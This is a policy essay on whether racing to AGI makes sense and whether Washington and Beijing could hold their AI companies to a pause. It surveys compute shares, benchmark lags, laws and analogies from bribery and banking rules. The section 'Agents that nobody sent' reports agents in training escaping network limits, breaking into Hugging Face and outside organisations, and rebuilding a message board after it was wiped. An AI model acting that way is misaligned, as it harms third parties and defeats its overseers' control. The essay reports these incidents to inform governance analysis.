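Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. The case rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or will do so. A government that accepts all four should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow its competitors, for example through export controls. Supporters of racing fear that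 an authoritarian state would use its advantage to entrench repression throughout the world.

Racing has two further attractions if developers can keep AI under control. Benefits such as cures for diseases arrive sooner, and safety research may itself need more capable models, both to study and to do the research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If pacing instead cut that speed from 0.5 to 0.25, the cut-offs in their example would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 and 1.5. Pacing would then no longer be possible at a hazard of 0.7, as it was before, and only racing would remain.

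The size of this effect is uncertain. Under pacing, researchers still get new models to study, only more slowly. Sheehan notes that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, which suggests that researchers still have much to learn from existing models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the race increases several risks at once, including loss of control, misuse by whoever wins and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubts about one are little reason to dismiss the others. If a race carried five independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one materialising would be 23%. The race also increases the risk of preventive war, because a state that expects a rival to gain complete domination has a motive to attack first. A public drive for a decisive lead therefore invites the sabotage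 that Hendrycks and his colleagues expect.

They also doubt that winning would bring such domination. If it did not, the losers could catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening. They argue that racing makes sense only if the rival is certain to race, but a country's own conduct affects what its rival does.

The payoffs show why that certainty matters. Their table for the pro-racing view is a prisoner's dilemma that gives each side 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. If any racing, by either side, also does expected damage of 3 to both, the payoffs become 3, 1, −1 and −3, in the same order. A country that is sure its rival will race should still race, since −1 is better than −3. But it should restrain itself if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below 50%. If the damage is only 1.5, that threshold falls to 20%.

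Supporters of leadership can still argue that a lead makes restraint feasible, and the figures from Roussel and colleagues partly support them. When the states are equal, C has to reach 8.9 before one will pause while its rival races, but a state with an 88% chance of winning will do so at 1.4. In the same model, a race between the two carries a 15% risk of losing control however far ahead the leader is, so a lead reduces that risk only if the leader uses it to slow down.

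## How many developers are close enough to the frontier to break a bargain?

A leader can use its lead to slow down only until somebody catches up, and the same is true of leaders who make an agreement. An outside developer is close enough to break the agreement if, before it ends, the developer can match the best capabilities that existed when the members stopped. The longer the agreement lasts, the more developers can break it. A company three years behind could break a ten-year halt but not a one-year pause.

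If every developer within reach of the frontier is American or Chinese, a bargain between Washington and Beijing covers them all. If there are eight or ten of them and their governments have little control, restraint depends on the companies, as advocates of a common rule expect. If some are in France, South Korea or the Gulf, the two powers need those governments to cooperate as well.

### Who has the computing power

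Computing power is the easiest input to count, and American companies own most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about 25% and Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, infers ownership from chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

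That leaves about 24% for everyone else, including xAI and American cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so companies in third countries own less than a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break ownership down by where the chips are located, so it cannot show how much computing power a third country could access within its borders.

The companies that train the best models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at 1 million or more, and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total. Even with Google DeepMind and Meta's lab included, the five labs probably used less than half of the computing power in operation. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems or serves cloud customers, so a newcomer with enough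 money could try to outbid the current users instead of waiting for new chips.

China's total computing power is uncertain. Epoch's 5% is about a million H100 equivalents, and it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million by working backwards from demand. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the computing power rented from cloud companies at 670,000 to 9 million, a range too wide to be much use.

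### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Excluding the upper part of that rental range, all Chinese companies together have about half to twice as much computing power as OpenAI alone. Yet their best models are only months behind the frontier. Most of the evidence for this compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as the gap between Chinese models and the frontier.

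Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier had not been clearly better. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher than the older closed one.

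The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It estimated task difficulty and model ability together, and put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the frontier. The lag was about two months by DeepSeek's own figures.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight. On five public tests in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On two non-public tests that CAISI used, it scored 44% and 46%, against 78% and 79% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch's estimate close to CAISI's. However, the newsletter Interconnects objects that both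 organisations test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use, so neither figure settles how far apart the models are in practice.

Results for cyberattacks are similar. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and about seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* most recently put the gap at six to seven months, for GLM-5.3,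 on October 16.

Measuring the gap between developers in months can hide large differences between the top models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a news report, describes a joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, and leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

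### At least eight companies within nine months

Epoch's index also allows a rough count of the developers close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a model's gap in points by 14 and multiplying by 12 gives its lag in months. The table applies this to models that Epoch had scored by late May 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Approximate lag |
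|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 months |

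By CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek is also close enough to count, which makes eight developers. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, about ten months behind, so xAI would be a ninth only if a later model did better. The scores are uncertain enough that the order of companies a point or two apart means little. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159.

Four companies, all American, were within four months of the best model, and at least eight, all American or Chinese, were within nine months. This supports the bilateral view for a pause of a year or less, provided that the American and Chinese governments can control eight or more companies. The number of Chinese companies in this group may be growing. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that more Chinese companies were reaching their country's frontier.

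### How others could catch up

On the day of a freeze, a developer that builds on a leading Chinese open-weight model might be no further behind the frontier than that model, whatever the developer's own record. AISI notes that nobody can withdraw weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

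Developers can enable some kinds of harm without catching up to the frontier. Epoch reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A bargain that froze the frontier would not remove this danger.

Developers can use distillation to copy much of a better model's skill without doing the research behind it, but distillation is less help in surpassing that model. During a freeze, followers could keep copying the frozen models unless the owners restricted access to them.

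Copying may account for less of China's progress than Washington assumes. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work. The team behind its models released its first model in March 2021. If skill is the main explanation, blocking copying would slow Z.ai only a little. Neither explanation is backed by a measurement of how much of the gap copying closes.

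Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, came close to GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about one eleventh of the training computation, according to Epoch's estimates. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would occupy 1,700 chips for 100 days. About 750 chips, the threshold for Chinese customers in the American chip rule of November 2026, would finish it in a little over seven months. Besides the final run, developers also have to pay for chips for experiments and staff who know what to try.

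Most third-country developers depend on Nvidia's chips or American cloud companies, so the US government could slow them more easily than it can Chinese developers. Their alternative would be Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

### Developers in third countries

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a developer there has used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a threshold they took from a California law. No developer in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had crossed it by July 30, 2026. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with estimated computing power below the threshold. Poleg (2026), in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up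 Epoch's estimates for notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

These results show which developers spend the most, but developers that spend less may also be close to the frontier. Kimi K2.5 would fall far below the same threshold, though it was only months behind. Mistral or Cohere could be equally close without crossing it. The results also leave out Large 4, which Mistral released in October, after the July cut-off.

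Older scores show a large gap. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121.2 on Epoch's index in April 2024, below the 126 that GPT-4 had scored thirteen months earlier. Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2023, scored 103.5, about 22 points behind GPT-4. Both results are too old to show where either developer stands now.

Other governments are funding their own models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams, including LG AI Research and SK Telecom, to build national models with public support. Since 2024, Japan has subsidised computing power for developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. India's national AI programme picked the start-up Sarvam AI in 2025 to build a large language model with subsidised chips.

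CAISI's comparison covers only American and Chinese models, and both open-weight models in AISI's comparison were Chinese, so neither can place these national efforts on the same scale. A state-backed developer that builds on a Chinese open-weight model might score well without being able to train its successor. To judge whether that developer could break a bargain, inspectors would need to know how many chips it has and how fast its own research improves on the models it downloads.

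### A lag of months and a pause of years

If a developer is ℓ months behind when the freeze begins and advances at v times the frontier's earlier speed, it reaches the frozen frontier after ℓ/v months.

| Lag when the freeze begins | Full speed (v = 1) | Half speed (v = 0.5) | Quarter speed (v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
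| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

At full speed, a developer four to eight months behind would be four to eight months ahead of the members by the end of a one-year pause, and 16 to 20 months ahead by the end of a two-year pause. At half speed, a developer eight months behind would not reach the frontier during a one-year pause but would during a two-year one. The last row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that the nearest developer outside the two powers is a couple of years behind. Such a developer would threaten only a pause of two years or more.

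The companies four to eight months behind the frontier are Chinese, and a bilateral bargain would bind them. An outsider could threaten the bargain on a similar timescale if it built on their published weights, and the outcome would then depend on how fast it progressed. Nobody has measured how fast a follower progresses during a pause, because the leading developers have never paused. It would probably slow down without new discoveries to learn from, but it might speed up if researchers left the paused companies to join it.

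Epoch notes that its estimates may understate the gap because the leading companies do not always release their best models. If members paused development when their internal models were six months ahead of the ones they sold, lags of four to eight months would become ten to fourteen. A one-year pause would then be much safer, as long as nobody stole the internal models.

### Do laggards race harder?

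A developer that could catch up might still choose not to. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online to play in pairs, each as a company, in the same race that Pham and colleagues later gave to language models. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe, and Unsafe moved them half a step further than Safe. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted nine rounds on average.

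A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and fewer Unsafe choices lowered the risk in proportion. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

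The rules may explain why the higher risk deterred so few players. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe share the prize of 100 and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4. Even in the riskiest group, the chance of losing it all is 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. If a player had just chosen Safe while level with the opponent, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as when the opponent had chosen Safe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third.

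On these figures, a player one step behind a safe leader was less likely to turn to Unsafe than a player level with an unsafe rival, while a player two steps behind was about as likely. If AI developers behave the same way, restraint by the leaders would help restrain laggards, but a large gap could cancel the effect.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weak. The effect is barely significant in the fullest version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). It also reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, whose odds of choosing Unsafe again fell by about 16% with each step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

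The experiment also left out much of what a laggard would face under a bargain. Its players risked only their own earnings, so a reckless winner could not harm the loser. Each player had only one competitor, could not copy the leader's work and had no agreement to join. A laggard might behave quite differently if it could get chips or a share of the benefits by joining an agreement.

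## Can Washington and Beijing bind their own companies?

Every company known to be within nine months of the frontier is American or Chinese, but a government with legal authority over a company may still fail to control it. In the earlier example with three companies in each state, a bargain survives if one company races but not if two do. If each company has an independent 2% chance a year of escaping its government's control, the bargain has a 97% chance of lasting five years. At 10% a year, that falls to 55%, so each government has to be almost certain that it can control its companies.

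### What binds American companies

American law sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its AI models. The closest thing to a national policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have independent directors follow up on the findings.

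The promises have no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no agency supervises the companies and that there are no penalties. The companies do not have to publish the audits, and the Accord sets no test for whether an auditor is independent. Microsoft, which published a draft code of conduct for its own models the same month, did not sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on December 3. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, and minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then.

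An executive order of June 2 is also voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that no American agency has both the skill to test such models and the authority to stop one. CAISI has the most skill, but it tests American models only by agreement with their developers. In April the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations.

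In early August the White House met with the largest companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. It kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Private rules would also do little to convince Beijing that American rules bind American companies.

The administration can still stop a company quickly. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, fearing that adversaries would get around Fable's safeguards. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone, and both models were off the market for weeks. This is the best evidence that Washington can bind a frontier developer without new legislation. But the law covers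 transfers to foreigners, and it does not clearly let the government stop an American company from training a larger model at home with American staff.

Washington has also punished a company for wanting more restraint. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude models after the company insisted on guarantees about their military use. In April an appeals court refused Anthropic's request to block the ban temporarily, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay on economic pressure and AI.

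### State laws and the attempts to override them

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

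New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later. All three laws make companies reveal more about their safety work, but a company can comply with them and still race its rivals.

Federal officials have put more effort into removing state rules than into writing national ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or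 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override state laws has been made through a statute.

The pressure may have worked anyway. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill written by a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite a trade group's request for a veto.

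The November elections may reverse the federal position. Democrats won majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the most advanced models, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The rewritten bill would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The changes reported so far do not include a limit on the speed of development.

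### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and managers can go to prison for the worst offences. An agreement among rival AI companies to delay better models looks much like an agreement to hold back output.

Safety is a weak defence for such a promise. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition is harmful should take the argument to Congress. In 1969 the four main American carmakers settled Justice Department charges that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. Advocates of pacing want to improve safety rather than delay it, but the case shows that an agreement about the speed of technical progress can bring a lawsuit.

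Each company is allowed to slow down on its own, and since a 1961 Supreme Court decision competitors have been largely free to lobby together for a legal limit. American companies can therefore lobby for a common rule much more safely than they can agree on one among themselves. The regular safety meetings planned under the Accord are easier to defend than such an agreement, as long as the companies do not use them to discuss release dates.

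### What the companies' promises have been worth

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise, and its response now depends partly on its competitors. It paused some training that summer after its models broke into outside systems, although it no longer had a firm pledge to do so. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

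At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its framework in August 2025, six months late. Nobody outside the companies could penalize xAI for the delay.

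AI companies have paused for weeks after an embarrassing failure, but they have also weakened promises that would have held them back while competitors advanced. Models of racing companies predict this behavior. It is also a reason to expect some cooperation with a government that imposed the same limit on everyone.

### What Beijing controls

The main Chinese control on AI models is registration. Since August 2023, a company offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025. Unlike the United States, China thus has a mandatory check before release.

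The tests mostly cover content. The technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them forms of prohibited speech, and requires assessors to ask a model at least 1,000 questions. The model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a company could train a far more capable model, or sell one only abroad, without being subject to them. China Focus notes that Chinese laboratories already sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

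Beijing has more say over what companies buy. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By May 11, 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Chinese guidance is a likely reason, though American conditions on the sales may also have contributed.

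Chinese officials also restrict what technology and which people can leave the country. Companies have needed a licence to export recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. In 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly kept some employees' passports. Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved to Singapore that year and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of the deal in January 2026.

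Beijing could use these powers to hold companies to a bargain, but it built them for other purposes. Asia Society finds that expertise and authority are split between different bodies in China, as they are in Washington. Agencies with power over companies, such as the Cyberspace Administration and the police, do not specialise in testing frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, often described as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutes. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Those members do not appear to work as closely with Chinese laboratories as CAISI does with American ones.

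China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, is the best official guide to what Beijing regards as dangerous. It covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control, but it is not legally binding. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary. At the end of 2025, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese.

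Beijing would also have to change its own policy to restrain open-weight releases. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source communities in its plan to spread AI through the economy. Open-weight models win foreign users for Chinese technology even though American law keeps Chinese companies from buying the best chips.

### Where Beijing's control runs out

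In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration began an investigation, and it then had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange within a year and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, which is roughly a thousand times California's maximum fine. A company can defy Beijing once, but the punishment can be severe enough to deter others.

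Beijing can punish a company this way only if it sees the offence, and a stock listing is public. Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to a secret training run, because both need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to almost nothing that summer and was back to about 21% by January 2022. The estimate is imprecise because miners can disguise their location, but it suggests that a large hidden industry survived the ban.

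Local officials had helped miners before China banned cryptocurrency mining. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, arranged subsidies and electricity for a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's power, and his staff falsified statistics to hide the mining, which went on for about four years. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. In AI, a follower eight months behind a frozen frontier would need far less than four years of hidden training to overtake it.

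Large Chinese companies also resist Beijing without openly defying it. Asia Society reports that companies resisted early attempts by China's National Data Administration to list the data they hold, because the data are commercially valuable. After its success in early 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, as officials had encouraged, but went back to Nvidia's for training when the Huawei chips caused problems. A limit on AI development would cost these companies much more than a data inventory or a preferred supplier, so Beijing should expect more resistance to it.

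### Agents that nobody sent

Putnam's concept of involuntary defection assumes that someone chose to break the agreement, even if the government did not. In 2026, however, companies lost control of what their own systems did.

Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models from around the world, including many Chinese ones. No person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

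Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. If each incident appeared in a single record, an inspector who read 1,000 records at random would have had less than a 3% chance of finding any. AI agents also reached the Australian government's Medicare portal in 2026, so the problem already extends to a third country's public systems.

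The companies did most of the immediate containment, while state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI. The Accord that followed includes controls to stop models from gaining access to systems in unexpected ways, and in December the companies promised to announce by the end of the month how they would do this. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to help Congress assess the causes of such incidents. Washington could also report them to Beijing through the two governments' new incident channel.

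Retaliating against a government makes little sense in such cases, since neither the state nor the company chose the act. Making companies pay for the damage would still give them a reason to build better barriers. Prompt reporting is harder to require. New York's 72-hour limit could not have produced a report in May because OpenAI did not understand what had happened until July, so for those two months Washington could not have told a foreign government about it.

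### How companies got around trade rules

Economic controls give some idea of how companies respond to expensive rules. China Focus cites work by the economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, who found that China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024. Total US goods imports kept growing because companies bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Japanese companies responded similarly. Of those operating in China, 81% adopted some strategy to reduce their exposure between 2012 and 2022, but only 18 to 20% decoupled, and 43% expanded elsewhere while keeping their Chinese operations.

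The essay argues that AI will be easier to control because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, whereas tariffs had to change the behaviour of some 50,000 exporters. The small number does help, since officials can summon every chief executive. The essay also claims that no company can avoid a technical standard by rerouting, but the record of chip controls is evidence against this.

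In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and on the speed of data exchange between chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering a legal version of its leading chip with slower data exchange, and it later did the same with its next generation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the newer chips. Washington restricted both versions a year after the first limits, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new ones. A cap on training runs at 10²⁴ operations would invite the same response. Companies could design runs that stay just below it or split one run into several.

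Enforcement also depends on how hard officials push a powerful company. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips and was accused of helping China get restricted ones. According to The New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026, after press reports on the case.

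### Bribery: one country's law becomes a convention

In two older agreements, governments promised each other to restrain companies that competed abroad, as they would in a bargain on AI. One concerns bribery. In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments totalling over $300 million, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other country had such a law, and German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999.

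American companies complained that they were losing business, and many first wanted Congress to weaken the law. When Congress did not repeal the ban, they had a strong reason to want the same ban for their competitors. The US government estimated in 1995 that foreign companies had recently used bribes to win about 100 contracts worth $45 billion from American ones. For two decades, American officials pressed other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, for a similar ban. Corruption scandals in Europe in the 1990s helped them. In December 1997, 33 countries signed a convention that requires each to prosecute its own companies for bribing foreign officials.

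Enforcement has been uneven. The OECD counted 427 people and companies punished for foreign bribery between 1999 and June 2014, all by just 17 of the 41 members at the time. The United States had acted in 128 bribery schemes and Germany, in second place, in 26. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, counted seven countries actively enforcing the convention in 2018 and two in 2022.

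Some governments protected important companies. In December 2006 Britain ended an investigation into arms sales by BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The United States filled part of the gap by prosecuting foreign companies with shares listed in New York. Siemens, for example, paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities in 2008. In February 2025 Trump paused new enforcement of the 1977 law for 180 days, on the grounds that it put American companies at a disadvantage, which was the companies' original complaint.

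The convention still changed behaviour. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam and found that bribery fell among those from member countries after members began a tougher round of reviews of one another. China and India have not joined. China made foreign bribery a crime in 2011 but has hardly enforced the law. The economist Anna D'Souza estimated that the convention reduced members' exports to highly corrupt countries by about 5.7% relative to less corrupt ones, which left business for companies from non-member countries.

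An AI agreement similar to those against bribery would probably have some effect on most companies, while a few governments quietly excused their own. Partial enforcement against bribery is still worth having because each corrupt contract it prevents reduces the harm, but a single excused AI company could be enough to restart the race.

### Bank capital: a bargain between two, then many

The Basel Accord of 1988 set a minimum for the capital banks hold against losses, and it spread much further than the convention on bribery. After Latin American governments failed to repay American banks in the early 1980s, Congress told regulators to raise capital requirements and seek similar rules abroad. American banks objected that Japanese banks could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, which they could also have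 applied to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other large financial powers joined the negotiations. In July 1988 they agreed that banks would hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets by the end of 1992.

Banks accepted the rule because they needed access to the two markets and because it covered their rivals. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that Washington largely aimed to shift some of the cost of regulation onto foreign banks. The bargain also required concessions, such as letting Japanese banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement.

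The Basel Accord is not a treaty and became binding on banks only when each government wrote it into national rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and later became law. The White House Accord leaves room for a similar step by stating that codifying its commitments may eventually make sense.

The Basel Accord met its target. The average capital ratio of large banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But banks also took risks that the accord's formula for required capital did not count. A bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of unused credit it promised a company for more than a year, and none if the promise lasted a year or less, so banks began to offer 364-day credit lines. In Japan, share prices fell by more than half after 1989, which wiped out much of the banks' capital.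 Supervisors let banks make up the difference partly by counting future tax savings they might never receive. By 2003 these accounted for about half of the core capital of the largest banks.

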